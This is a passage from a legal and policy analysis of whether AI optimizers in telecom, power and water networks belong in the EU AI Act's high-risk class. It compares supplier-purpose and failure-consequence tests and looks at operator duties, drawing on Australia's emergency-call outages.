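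The Commission can answer part of this objection, because an optimizer that sets relay thresholds would probably count as controlling another safety system, the last of the draft's six functions. But BSA asked the Commission to remove the matching example from the draft's chapter on products, arguing that the failure of a supervising system does not directly endanger anyone. If the Commission agreed and changed the infrastructure chapter to match, defenders of the backup argument would lose their best reply to the objection. Even the current rule does not cover a shared thermometer or the neighbouring cell, which keeps a service running but performs no safety function as the draft defines one.

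The argument also fails to address indirect harm, and better engineering cannot change that. A relay protects a power line by disconnecting it, which prevents a fire but can leave customers without electricity. Good protection therefore turns some of an optimizer's mistakes into outages. The argument is strong where the concern is direct physical harm, but anyone who relies on it must also use the product-safety argument, which holds that injuries caused by a lost service do not count under the Act.

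### The label would delay useful changes

The industry argues on economic grounds that optimizers save energy and prevent faults, while the high-risk duties would take time and staff for every system they covered. If most efficiency tools can do little harm, the burden of classing them all as high risk would outweigh the benefit. Eurelectric warns that documentation and logging requirements could "invalidate business cases", delay the development of machine-learning models and force companies to shut down useful algorithms for lack of resources. It also asks whether a company that uses a high-risk system internally takes on the duties of both supplier and user, which would mean more work for a utility that builds its own software.

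The Act offers little between full high-risk duties and none. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the exemption in Article 6(3) will rarely apply, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than perform a narrow or preparatory task.

At Rakuten's reported 20% saving, an operator spending €50 million a year on electricity for radio equipment would save €10 million annually, and a six-month delay would cost it €5 million. Elisa's reported drop in network incidents suggests that the software also improves reliability, but the figure covers incidents in general, so it does not show how many manual errors the software prevented.

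The weaker premise is that the high-risk label would cause a long delay. Neither Eurelectric's summary of its response nor the telecom associations' two 2025 papers give a figure for the cost or the delay, and one large operator's experience suggests otherwise. TM Forum's *Are telcos ready for the EU AI Act?*, written before the Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, quotes a lawyer who warned that network optimisation could well be high-risk. In the same article, Emilie Sirvent-Hien of Orange said the Act had "no major impact" on the company's activity, although it brought an administrative burden that Orange was prepared for. But Orange has a responsible-AI programme and the staff to run it, so its experience is a poor guide to what a small water company would face.

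The European Commission argues that the high-risk requirements promote trust in AI and encourage its use in sensitive areas. That may be true of a cautious utility that wants assurance before it lets software control its pumps, but the Commission offers no measurement of this effect.

Eurelectric's supporters can point out that compliance is slow. William Fry expects risk management, documentation and logging to take months of design and testing, and warns that companies starting in 2027 will struggle to finish by August 2028. But lawmakers can give companies more time without changing the class, and have already done so. In October 2025 the telecom associations asked for a one-year postponement of the high-risk duties, and the EU later postponed the duties for infrastructure by sixteen months. In December, Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) asked for more time, with a common deadline of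 August 2028 and at least a year between when standards are published and when the duties start.

AIOTI, an alliance that promotes AI and connected devices, proposes another way to reduce the burden. In its consultation response, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), it wants the Commission to confirm that periodic upgrades do not count as substantial modifications, which would require a new conformity assessment. Software that changes every few weeks would benefit most. Regulators would have to be careful, because a routine update can also change how an optimizer behaves.

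The economic argument is most convincing against a label that covers every efficiency tool. Much of the compliance cost is the same whether an optimizer controls ten cells or ten thousand, but the savings grow with the number of cells, and so does the damage a bad change can do. Limiting the class to optimizers with wide reach would therefore put the duties on the systems whose savings can best cover the cost. Industry respondents argue mainly about which functions belong in the class and do not consider a limit based on reach.

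### Other laws already cover continuity of service

The argument that other laws already cover outages builds on the telecom associations' distinction between safety and security. Connect Europe and the GSMA note that the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity defines security as the ability to resist "any event" that may compromise availability. That can include a bad configuration change as well as an attack. If NIS2 and similar laws already require operators to keep services available and report serious failures, AI Act duties for the same outage would mostly add paperwork. The associations complain that operators already must report incidents under several laws with different thresholds, deadlines and authorities. They would prefer a single notification that all the authorities could share.

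The same paper also urges the EU to make sure that member states repeal overlapping provisions in their telecom laws, including "any other national regulations on quality or resilience". This weakens the industry's case for an exemption, which relies on other laws already covering the problem, because the industry is also asking governments to repeal some of those laws.

The associations could reply that they only want to remove duplication and would leave NIS2 in force. The passage supports them, since it is about national rules that overlap with NIS2 or the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. But their wording is broad enough to cover a national rule that is stricter than NIS2 on the kind of outage an optimizer might cause. The exemption would be easier to justify if they named the rules that have to stay.

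A further objection is that laws on continuity of service mainly bind the operator, while the AI Act puts most of its high-risk duties on the supplier. AIOTI observes that a supplier cannot report a serious incident properly without the operator's help. An operator may also need the supplier to explain why a model switched off a particular cell. A large operator can demand that help in its contract, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

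Liability law does not fully close this gap. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, if an AI system meant to improve a grid malfunctioned and damaged the network, the EU's Product Liability Directive might not cover the loss. The grid company would then have to rely on national liability rules, which differ from country to country.

### "Not high-risk" does not mean "low risk"

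Even if all four arguments succeeded, they would establish only that the Act's heavy duties should not apply to an energy saver, not that it rarely fails or that its failures do little damage. A supplier can determine from its product's intended purpose, without running any tests, that the product is not a safety component. Once the product is outside the high-risk class, the Act does not require the tests and incident reports that could show how risky it is.

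Most AI software also falls outside the high-risk class. The Florence School of Regulation quotes the Commission's earlier guidelines on the definition of AI, which say that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. The absence of duties therefore doesn't mean that an optimizer has been assessed as less risky than other systems.

The Commission excluded the grid-imbalance forecaster from the high-risk class even though it accepted that a malfunction could disrupt the electricity supply. It was deciding which harms the law should count, rather than judging the forecaster to be low risk. The draft blurs this distinction elsewhere by labelling exempted systems "low risk".

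Most supporters of the exclusion argue on legal grounds that optimizers are not high-risk. The telecom associations dispute which kinds of damage should count, and Eurelectric disputes which algorithms the definition should cover. Neither offers failure rates or estimates of how many people an error could affect. BSA comes closer to addressing evidence when it asks the Commission to count only real risks, not theoretical ones, but it proposes this as a condition for classing a system as high-risk and does not try to show that the excluded systems are safe.

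AIOTI goes further, stating that "Human safety and health is not affected" even when a network is disrupted. It argues that connectivity services do not directly harm people or property, but this does not rule out indirect harm.

A documented death after an outage blocked an emergency call would disprove AIOTI's statement, but the telecom associations could accept that the death happened and still argue that telecom or security law, rather than the AI Act, should deal with it.

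## The case for classing them by the consequences of failure

The opposing view is that an optimizer that can cut off an essential service belongs in the high-risk class, whatever its supplier built it to do. Someone who cannot call an ambulance is in the same danger whether the software that switched off the transmitter was meant to save electricity or to protect the mast. Most of the argument comes from the AI Act and the European Commission's draft guidelines, which apply a test of consequences to ordinary products but not to infrastructure.

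At least one industry engineer reads the Act this way. In a July 2026 paper, Sharma of Ericsson calls telecom AI that manages critical infrastructure "likely high-risk under Annex III". This contradicts the draft guidelines, which had put network optimisation outside the high-risk class two months earlier. The paper is weak legal authority because it gives no legal reasoning for the claim, and Sharma is proposing a checking tool that would be more useful if high-risk duties applied.

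Sharma makes a more useful technical claim, that telecom standards include no step for checking an AI system's individual decisions before they change the live network. An operator that distrusts one decision can only switch off the whole function, which also stops the good decisions. If this is right, no common standard gives operators the safeguards that the high-risk duties would require.

### Why the supplier's purpose is a poor guide to risk

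In the product chapter of its draft, the European Commission compares the Act's two tests for a safety component, whether its purpose is protective and whether its failure would be dangerous, and accepts that meeting either is enough. The purpose test relies on what the supplier has written about the system, while the failure test relies on the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail and the effects. The Commission rates the supplier's control over the outcome as "high" under the purpose test and "lower" under the failure test.

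The main criticism of intended purpose as the only test is that it can class identical products differently. Suppose two companies sell the same pump controller, one as pressure protection and the other as energy management. The two products would fall into different classes, although the same bug would burst a pipe in either case. The test also rewards the company that promises less. The Commission's rule against contradictory marketing doesn't solve this, because it applies only to suppliers that advertise the protective use.

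A supplier's purpose also describes what happens when the software works, but a risk tier is supposed to reflect what happens when it fails. Article 3(2) of the Act, reproduced in law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, neither of which depends on what the supplier hoped to achieve.

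For ordinary products, the European Commission largely classes AI by the consequences of failure. AI that a crop sprayer uses only to save chemicals can still be a safety component if it might cause the machine to spray someone nearby. Lane assistance sold as a comfort feature can qualify because unexpected steering could cause a collision. The Commission also considers how much influence the AI has over the hazard. A closed-loop energy saver controls whether a transmitter is on, so it strongly influences coverage.

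According to the Commission, to "endanger" someone means to increase a hazard, whether or not anyone is hurt. One of its examples is an AI system that "prevents a protective response", which in context refers to a product's own protection, such as an emergency stop. Supporters of the consequences view can extend the example to an energy saver that switches off an area's only transmitter, because everyone who lives there loses the protection of being able to call an ambulance. The Commission counts disabling an emergency stop as endangerment even though doing so does not start the blade, and supporters can point to this if an opponent objects that the energy saver does not cause the heart attack.

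### How the infrastructure chapter narrows the test

The European Commission's draft lists six safety functions for infrastructure, and the list excludes any component that qualifies only because of the consequences of its failure. That omission fits poorly with the rest of the chapter, which opens with Recital 55's warning about what a failure could do and refers back to the product chapter for the definition of a safety function.

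Several of the chapter's examples also depend on what happens when the AI fails. The bridge detector is high-risk partly because, if it failed, staff might not learn in time that a bridge was about to collapse. A tool that predicts road maintenance is not high-risk, partly because its malfunctioning "would not endanger the safety" of the system. These reasons are relevant only if the consequences of failure matter for classifying infrastructure AI. If they do, the Commission should also have considered what happens when a network optimizer fails, but it didn't.

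Software should qualify as a safety component if its supplier intends it to do a job in which its failure would endanger people. The Commission's best textual defence is that Annex III covers only AI systems "intended to be used" as safety components. Perhaps this wording adds a requirement of intention for infrastructure, even if a component can generally qualify through the consequences of its failure. But Article 6(1) uses the same phrase for products, and the Commission applies the failure test there anyway. Since the definition is also the same, the failure test should apply to infrastructure too.

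The treatment of cybersecurity tools supports this reading. The Commission explains in a footnote to the product chapter that Recital 55 excludes pure cybersecurity components only in critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, such a component can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. So the legislators wrote a narrower rule for infrastructure when they wanted one, but they wrote none that removes the failure test.

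Their July 2026 amendment points in the same direction. Article 6(1a) says that pure optimizers are not safety components "for the purposes of this Regulation", so it covers infrastructure as well as products (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 6(1b), which brings dangerous optimizers back in, begins "Notwithstanding paragraph 1a" and must have the same scope, so a phone company that relies on the exclusion has to accept the exception too. The law firm DLA Piper likewise concludes that an optimizer still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, though it is writing about AI in products.

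The history of the amendment is less helpful to either side. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) described the new definition as a way to limit the number of high-risk systems "in products". The negotiators were arguing over machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, so it would be a stretch to claim that they meant either to include grid and telecom optimizers in the class or to exclude them.

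Timing is also a problem. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, the new paragraphs of Article 6 apply only from 2 August 2028. The duties for infrastructure begin eight months earlier. During those months, anyone arguing for classification by the consequences of failure would have to rely on Article 3(14) alone.

### Broken pipes and lost calls

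Restoring the failure test would not determine the risk class of every optimizer. The argument has a modest version and an ambitious one, and the text supports one better than the other.

The modest version covers optimizers whose errors can cause physical damage. For example, a supplier may design a pump controller only to buy electricity when it is cheap, but the controller can also raise the pressure in a main until it bursts. The draft does not class this controller as high-risk, because its purpose is to save money. It would be a safety component under the failure test, for the same reason as the optimizer in the gas appliance. The Commission has no good answer to this version of the case, which someone can accept without believing that a lost service counts as an injury.

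The ambitious version of the argument also covers the energy saver, which damages nothing. The text is less clear here, because a court could decide that only physical hazards "endanger" anyone. Supporters' best evidence that lost services also count is how the Commission has treated other systems.

### The ambulance and the call for it

One of the draft's high-risk examples is an intelligent traffic control system that exchanges data with road users. It recognises traffic, makes decisions and gives some road users priority over others. The European Commission names better traffic flow on busy roads as a key advantage, so the system closely resembles an autonomous optimizer. It is high-risk because a malfunction could cause collisions or gridlock, or obstruct emergency services. The Commission calls the resulting risks "direct and immediate".

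When a traffic controller fails in this way, the streets jam and an ambulance reaches its patient late, while an energy saver that switches off the wrong mobile cell can leave a caller with no signal to summon one. The patient gets worse in both cases. The software acts by itself each time, but it causes injury only if there is already an emergency, which it did not cause. The phone failure may be more serious, because an ambulance stuck in traffic is at least on its way and its driver can look for another road.

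The comparison is limited because a faulty traffic controller can also cause collisions, which would probably make it high-risk even if it never delayed an ambulance. The example therefore shows that the Commission counts the obstruction of emergency services as a harm, but not that this harm is enough by itself to make a system high-risk. The Commission should still explain why the draft doesn't mention this harm for telecoms and says only, in one sentence, that they lack a direct safety function.

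Another high-risk example is an AI system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. People can fall ill from the water they receive even if no pipe breaks, which makes this example closer to a loss of phone service than a bridge collapse is. But contaminated water makes people ill directly, while losing phone service harms only those who need help at the time, so the example only partly supports the ambitious version.

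A stronger comparison is point 5(d) of Annex III, which classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending out first responders. Under the draft, then, a supplier has heavy duties if its software prioritizes emergency calls, but none if its software can prevent those calls from connecting.

Defenders of the draft can point out that call-sorting software makes a judgement about a particular person in an emergency, while an energy saver never deals with callers. The legislators also expressly listed call sorting but not network optimisation. Both points are fair and explain how the difference arose, but neither reduces the harm to a caller who gets no answer.

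### Serious incidents that no supplier has to report

The Act defines a serious incident much more broadly than it defines its high-risk class. Article 3(49), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or another listed outcome, and it isn't limited to high-risk systems.

Article 73 requires suppliers to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems. If an energy saver outside that class malfunctioned and someone died after failing to reach an ambulance, the death could meet the definition of a serious incident, but the supplier would not have to report it under the Act.

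Supporters of the consequences view can also point to the word "indirectly" in the definition of an incident. It shows that the legislators knew AI could kill someone through a chain of events and thought such deaths serious enough to include. Opponents can reply that the legislators left the word out of the definition of a safety component, perhaps because they wanted a closer link between the system and the harm before imposing the heavy duties. That is a reasonable way to read a statute, but the argument is weaker than it seems because the definition of a safety component does not contain the word "directly" either.

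The two definitions also serve different purposes. The one for reporting can be broad because suppliers only have to tell the authorities what has already happened, whereas the one for classification imposes costs on every supplier in advance, including those whose products never hurt anyone. The mismatch therefore does not prove that optimizers belong in the high-risk class.

Incident reports would be some of the best evidence for the Commission's yearly review of Annex III, but the Act doesn't require them from suppliers of excluded systems. The Commission could therefore keep optimizers out of the high-risk class for lack of evidence that they cause harm, when some of that evidence is missing because of the exclusion. Outage reports under telecom and cybersecurity law can fill part of the gap if they identify the software that made the change that caused the outage.

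A high-risk label would not fill the gap completely, because a disruption of infrastructure must be "irreversible" as well as serious to be reportable. If engineers restore a phone network the next morning, a supplier could argue that the disruption was reversible, however many people it had cut off. The outage would then be reportable only if it led to another listed outcome, such as a death, and somebody traced that outcome to the AI system.

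Lawmakers could also solve the reporting problem without reclassifying anything. They could extend Article 73 to every AI system that changes live infrastructure without a person's approval, and leave the testing and conformity assessment duties unchanged. Anyone who finds only the reporting argument convincing should prefer this narrower remedy.

### Would the class become too large?

Almost any software in a phone network can contribute to an outage. A ticketing tool can misfile an urgent fault, and a bad load forecast can lead an engineer to shut down the wrong equipment. If every such system were high-risk, the class would amount to "AI used by phone companies" and would no longer single out the dangerous ones. Legislators had this worry in 2026, and explained in the seventh of *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* that the term "safety component" should include only AI systems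 that could harm people's health and safety or property.

Supporters can accept that aim, which is itself about consequences, and limit their test to optimizers that can themselves remove a service people rely on for their safety, where no independent backup would keep the service running. The Commission already uses similar limits when it considers how much influence a system has over a hazard and whether there is a backup. The ticketing tool would then fall outside the class. So would the forecaster, unless other software acted on its forecasts automatically. The energy saver would stay in if it could switch off the last cell serving an area.

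The broader test might still cover some advisory tools by accident. Their suppliers could use the exemption in Article 6(3), and regulators would then at least know the tools exist.

The European Commission also requires the danger to be more than theoretical, which is harder to show. Suppose that the people in a village make one emergency call every two days on average, and that an energy saver with a wrong threshold switches off their only cell for four hours. The chance of a call during those hours is about 8%, so a supplier could plausibly describe an injury as unlikely. But if the same threshold went out to 600 such villages on the same night, about 50 calls would fail. It would be almost certain that some callers would lose their connection, even though nobody could predict which ones.

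An indirect injury can therefore be a remote possibility or a near certainty, depending on a system's reach. This gives supporters a reason to add a reach threshold to their test, which would also keep small installations out of the class. The Act already considers reach for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 3(65) defines their systemic risk partly by their "reach" and by foreseeable effects on public health and safety.

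### Could a supplier know its class in advance?

A supplier knows what its software is meant to do but may not know what would happen if it failed at a particular customer's site. If software that saves energy in a mobile network failed, the result could be harmless in a city where several cells overlap but dangerous in a valley with one mast. If the class depends on consequences, the supplier might have to study every network before selling the product, which would be difficult for a small company.

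The Act offers a partial solution. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the supplier sets. The supplier could state that its software must never control the only cell in an area, and program it to reject any command to do so. An operator that removed this check and used the software in the valley might then take on the supplier's duties under Article 25. A written condition without such a check should not be enough, because the system's class would again depend on the supplier's wording.

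Product suppliers already have to do this kind of analysis. The maker of a gas appliance must work out what its AI could do to the flame before it knows whether the AI is a safety component. A phone network is harder to analyse, since more systems interact and the layout changes from week to week, so the objection is partly right. But the Commission's rule doesn't offer certainty either, because the class depends on whether the customer is a designated critical entity, which the customer may keep secret.

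### What Recital 55 can and cannot do

Recital 55 is the strongest legal objection to the consequences view. Its opening sentence, which DATUREX's *Recital 55* reproduces, at first seems to support that view. One of its reasons for including infrastructure, "appreciable disruptions in the ordinary conduct of social and economic activities", seems to describe a lost service much more than a burst pipe.

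But a lawyer for the phone company would be right to start by pointing out that the sentence is about the failure of *safety components*. It explains why the legislators listed them, but it doesn't define everything whose failure disrupts society as one. The recital goes on to require direct protection, which an energy saver does not provide.

The objection is weaker against the modest version. If the recital's description were complete, no AI system in infrastructure could count as a safety component solely because of the consequences of its failure. Half of the definition in Article 3(14) would then have no effect there, but a recital cannot override an article. Article 6(1b), which is binding and two years newer than the recital, makes it even harder to read the recital as complete.

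The recital is a stronger objection to the ambitious version. A court could apply the failure test to infrastructure and still use the recital's emphasis on direct protection to decide what "endanger" means. It could then class the pump controller as high-risk because it can burst a main, but not the energy saver, which can only take away a signal.

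## The case for regulating the operator instead of the AI system

If a court decided that a lost phone signal does not "endanger" anyone under the AI Act, other laws would have to protect the caller. Supporters of the third view, which puts the duties on the operator, think those duties belong in these other laws anyway, because the danger comes from how a company designs and changes a whole service.

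### Three ways to switch off the same cell

A duty on the phone company to keep emergency calls working would apply whether a person, a script or an AI system caused an outage. Suppose the only transmitter in a valley is switched off at two in the morning. An engineer may have typed the wrong site number, a script may have applied a threshold suited to a city, or an AI system may have predicted that nobody would need the transmitter. In each case, someone who needs an ambulance has no signal. The AI Act could apply only to the third case, and only after lawyers had settled whether the software was an AI system and what its supplier intended it to do. A duty on the phone company avoids both disputes.

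The operator knows things the supplier may not, such as whether a valley has a second transmitter or a competitor's network reaches it. The operator also decides how many sites the software can control, and can try a new setting on ten cells before applying it to ten thousand.

Change control is hard to apply to autonomous optimizers because the company must decide what counts as a change. Companies developed the process for work that people plan. An engineer describes the change, a colleague reviews it, someone tests it, and the team carries it out at a quiet hour with a way to undo it. Energy-saving software may make thousands of configuration changes a night, too many for people to review each one. But if the company reviews only the installation, the software may later act in conditions that the test never covered.

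A workable compromise is to approve limits instead of individual commands. The operator tests the optimizer against those limits, and a separate program rejects any command that breaks them, such as switching off the last cell serving an area. But an operator will do this only if something makes it examine the optimizer's design before the software acts, and many existing rules apply only after the service has failed.

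### What EU law requires of operators

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 is the broadest of these laws. Article 21 requires operators in sectors such as energy, water, telecoms and cloud computing to manage the risks to the systems they use. Their measures must cover risk analysis, backups, the purchase and maintenance of systems, and the security of direct suppliers. A conscientious phone company would therefore examine an energy saver before switching it on. But the directive does not prescribe a test for such software, and it leaves the company considerable freedom to judge which measures are proportionate.

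Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which the European Commission adopted under NIS2, sets more specific rules for cloud platforms, data centres, content delivery networks and some other online services. These companies must have procedures for changes to software, hardware and configuration. They must document each change and, depending on their risk assessment, test it and assess its potential impact before making it. This should lead a cloud company to examine an optimizer before using it, although the regulation contains no guidance on applying the procedure to software that makes changes continuously. Phone networks, power grids and water utilities are not covered, and are subject only to the general wording of Article 21 and any rules their national authorities add.

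Authorities can audit the most important operators covered by NIS2 before anything has gone wrong. An auditor could ask how a phone company tested its energy-saving system, but does not have to.

NIS2 requires an operator to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, normally within a further month, a final report that includes the likely root cause. The final report could reveal that an optimizer caused an outage. But reporting near misses is voluntary, so an authority may never hear of a dangerous command that an engineer caught in time.

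The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires operators that member states have designated as critical entities to assess the risks to their essential service whenever necessary and at least every four years. They must then take measures to prevent disruptions and recover from them. A water company might include its pump controller in that assessment. But the directive does not specifically require a new assessment when the company installs an optimizer, and four years is a long time for software that may change every few weeks. After a significant disruption, the company must notify the authorities within 24 hours and then submit a detailed report.

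These resilience duties do not apply to the energy saver. Article 8 of the directive exempts digital infrastructure, including phone networks, and leaves it to NIS2. A phone company can therefore be a critical entity, which matters for the AI Act, without the duties that normally come with that status.

The European Electronic Communications Code, the EU's main telecom law, best fits the valley case. Under Article 108, member states must ensure that phone companies take all necessary measures to keep access to emergency services uninterrupted. Article 109 entitles people to call the emergency number 112 free of charge. Switching off the valley's only cell interrupts that access, whatever the reason. However, the Code requires a result without prescribing how a company should check its software. Because the duty is so broad, a cautious operator would study its optimizer, but a careless one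 might not discover the problem until an emergency call failed.

### The American 911 rules

US federal rules in the eCFR require mobile operators to transmit all wireless 911 calls to an emergency call centre or another designated authority. These rules also specify a result that the operator must achieve.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, requires companies that route 911 calls to the call centres to certify each year that they have taken reasonable measures to provide separate physical routes for their circuits, backup power and reliable network monitoring. This makes companies examine cables and generators before they fail, but it does not make them examine an optimizer. Two separate cables give no protection if the software sends the same bad setting to the equipment on both. The FCC also requires outage reports, but these come too late to stop the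 first failure.

### Australia's duties before and after an outage

Australia is a difficult case for the view that governments should regulate the operator instead of the AI system. Optus and Telstra, two of its largest phone companies, already had emergency-call duties when their networks failed. Optus's network failed during a firewall upgrade in September 2025, and Telstra's failed during maintenance on a time server in July 2026. Published accounts don't attribute either outage to AI.

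The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) regulates telecoms and sets the main rules for calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number. ACMA's *Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Determination 2019* (2025), in the version that took effect on 1 November 2025, includes these duties:

| Duty of the phone company | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Keep the network working as far as practicable, with alternative routes or an agreement with another company | At all times |
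| Connect emergency calls and carry them to the answering service | At every call |
| Take reasonable steps to test that emergency calls get through | No set time |
| Submit a plan for certain major changes | Six months before the change |
| Stop a cut-off base station from holding on to phones, so that they can look for another network | During an outage |
| Share information about the cause and extent of a large outage | During an outage |
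| Check on people whose emergency calls failed in a major outage | During and after the outage |
| Report the cause of a major outage, the failed calls and a plan to prevent a repeat | Within 45 days of restoring service |

The six-month plan is the only duty in the table that clearly applies before a change, and it would cover almost no optimizers. It is required for significant changes that will "fundamentally and adversely" alter how a network carries emergency calls, such as closing an old generation of mobile technology. An operator that installs an energy saver expects it to have no effect on emergency calls, so would see no reason to submit a plan. The testing duty is more useful, since a test call from the valley could reveal that its cell was in sleep mode, but the rules do not require a test when new software is installed.

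A revised industry code, which ACMA (2025) registered in October 2025, comes closer. It requires companies to test thoroughly any proposed change that may affect emergency calls. The April draft, Communications Alliance's *C536 2025 Public comment draft* (2025), covered changes to software, firmware and hardware, including in the part of the network that connects directly to phones. If a change would leave a company unable to deliver emergency calls, the draft required the company to delay the change until it could deliver those calls.

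The draft would require a phone company to test an energy saver before using it. A command to switch off the valley's only cell would arguably break the code, whether a person or a program issued it. The draft mentions AI only as an example of what a company can cite to show how it deals with network problems. That passage treats the AI tool as part of the safeguard and does not address whether the tool itself is safe.

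Of the phone rules discussed here, this code would do the most to make someone examine an optimizer in advance. Its weakness is that it relies on the company to recognise which changes may affect emergency calls. *Telstra outage sparks call for enforceable reliability standards* (Davis, 2026) reports that an outside review of the outage found that Telstra had not treated network timing as a high-risk function or clearly put anyone in charge of it. The review also criticised the company's change management and configuration control. According to Telstra's chief executive, the staff working on the time server had followed the relevant procedure. A company could misjudge an energy-saving optimizer in the same way if it thought of the software only as a way to cut its electricity bill.

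Telstra also had an earlier reason to improve. The Nightly's *Telstra penalised for disruption to emergency call service* describes a court-enforceable undertaking in which Telstra promised ACMA it would improve its change management after a failure of the emergency service for people with hearing or speech impairments. The promise covered the "relevant" processes, which may not have included network timing. The Nationals' *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction*, a statement from an opposition party, says Telstra admitted to a Senate inquiry that it had received warnings about a timing-related software issue.

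### The court action against Optus

ACMA (2026) took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court in July over the September 2025 outage. It alleges that on 1,005 occasions the company failed to give callers access to the emergency call service and carry their calls to the answering point. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per contravention, or about A$251 million for 1,005. Optus (2026) said it was reviewing the allegations and would respond.

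Both duties concern whether the calls got through. They don't prescribe how Optus should have planned or tested its upgrade, so even if ACMA wins on every claim, companies might learn little about what they must check before a change.

Penalties can still influence behaviour, because a company that expects to pay for failed emergency calls has a reason to check its software beforehand. Optus's record casts doubt on this. Subsidiaries of its parent group paid more than A$12 million in penalties over an outage in November 2023, and emergency calls failed again less than two years after that outage. Supporters of heavier penalties can reply that A$12 million was too little to change a large company's priorities. Critical Comms' *Triple Zero Custodian Bill passes, as Senate inquiry looms* reports that Parliament has since raised the maximum penalty to A$30 million.

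The same law formally established the Triple Zero Custodian, a government office that oversees the emergency call system. The law took effect on 31 October 2025 (Triple Zero Custodian, 2026), six weeks after the Optus outage. Officials' power to demand information extends to outages they reasonably believe will occur (Australian Government, 2025). They could therefore question a company about an optimizer before it did any harm, but only if they already had grounds to expect an outage.

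ACMA used its powers at the Custodian's request for the first time in late 2025. According to ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026), the regulator directed Optus to disclose its outage procedures and the testing it does before system changes. Regulators should require the same information about an optimizer, but ACMA required it from Optus only after the network had failed.

Other rules came late too. In response to the 2023 outage, the Australian Government (2024) directed ACMA in September 2024 to write duties on testing emergency calls and on releasing phones from cut-off base stations. ACMA's *Access emergency call service during network outages FAQs industry* confirms that the duties began on the deadline, 1 November 2025. Optus failed again before that date. Telstra's outage in July 2026 came after the duties had begun, so delay cannot explain both failures.

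Australia's experience does not strengthen the case for regulating the AI system instead. A high-risk label for AI would not have covered a firewall upgrade or a time server. The emergency-call duties applied to both companies and gave ACMA grounds to act against Optus.

### The Senate inquiry and the rules since

An Australian Senate committee examined eight failures between 2018 and July 2026 and reported in September 2026. Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands* (2026) describes the committee's 11 recommendations, which include modernising Australia's telecom law, automatically compensating people affected by outages and holding an independent inquiry into ACMA's role. The committee also wants the government to set up a public body to answer emergency calls in place of Telstra.

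The important recommendation for optimizers is a "comprehensive reliability framework" with performance standards and substantial civil penalties. Consumer advocates had asked for something similar. In ACCAN's *Rocky Triple Zero hearing exposes flaw at the heart of telco rules* (2025), the head of Australia's telecom consumer body told senators that the law does not regulate telecommunications as an essential service. A reliability standard could require companies to examine software that changes the network by itself. But if it only measured how many hours a year the network worked, it would again apply after the damage was done.

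The committee also recommended domestic roaming, which would let customers call and text over a competitor's network when their own has failed. Phones can already switch networks for emergency calls, provided the failed network releases them. Roaming helps regardless of what caused the failure, which fits the third view, but it helps least in places like the valley. Farmers' representatives told the inquiry that many rural locations have only one mobile provider, and *Senate report demands Triple Zero overhaul* (Crosby, 2026) quotes them on the difficulty of reaching emergency services in the countryside.

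The recommendations are not law, and the parties disagree about roaming. The Point reports that Labor senators opposed making roaming mandatory and that Coalition senators wanted to wait for a competition inquiry to finish.

Two other recent changes concern handsets, and neither would make a phone company examine an optimizer. Telecompaper's *ACMA revises rules for blocking phones unable to access triple zero* covers a revision of the 2024 rules on phones that cannot reach the emergency service, and its *Australia updates mobile phone standards to strengthen triple zero access* (2026) describes a new technical standard for phones that starts on 4 December. Another rule may at least produce better evidence. Since 30 June 2026, companies have had to publish information about their past outages, according to iTnews' *New ACMA rules to make telcos more accountable for outages*.

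### When the operator cannot inspect the software

The main objection to relying on operators is that they may not understand what they have bought. An engineer can read a script if the supplier provides the code. A supplier may keep an AI model secret, and even with full access, an engineer may not be able to tell why the model switched off a particular cell. The operator can test the model on past traffic, but only in the conditions it thinks to try. Diagnosis can be slow even without AI. AAP's *Optus sued by watchdog over triple zero network outage* reports that Optus and its supplier Nokia took 13 hours to understand the problem behind the September 2025 outage.

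In its submission to a government review of the emergency-call rules, Telstra (2026) argued that each obligation should go to the party best able to control the function concerned. Telstra wanted the rules to recognise the role of device makers, but the principle applies equally well to an energy-saving optimizer. The supplier controls how the model learns and when it changes, while the operator controls where the model runs and what backups exist. The principle therefore supports putting duties on both companies rather than on the operator alone.

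An operator might also try to blame the supplier. Under ACMA's Determination, a phone company's duties to connect and carry emergency calls do not apply if something beyond its control seriously impairs its ability to do so. The examples include customers' faulty equipment and damage by third parties, but not a supplier's faulty software. The wording still allows a phone company to argue that a hidden flaw in the model was beyond its control because nobody could have found it. A court should be sceptical, because the company chose the software and gave it control of the network.

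A further objection is that one supplier's mistake can disrupt many operators at once. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson software disrupted O2's network in Britain and SoftBank's in Japan on the same day. AI was not the cause, but a bad update to a widely used AI optimizer could spread in the same way. A phone company might accept the risk of a failed update because its customers could make emergency calls on a competitor's network. If the competitor had installed the same update, that backup could fail at the same time. Neither company would necessarily know what software the other used, so both could be careful and still miss the danger.

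### Passing duties to the supplier by contract

Supporters of the third view can answer that a phone company facing heavy penalties can refuse to buy an energy saver unless the supplier accepts duties of its own. The contract could require test results from similar networks, a log of every decision, notice before each model update and engineers on call during an outage. It could also let the operator try each update on a few cells first, and require a control that stops the software and restores the earlier settings. Several of these terms resemble the AI Act's high-risk duties, so the operator could get much of the same protection without a change in the software's risk tier.

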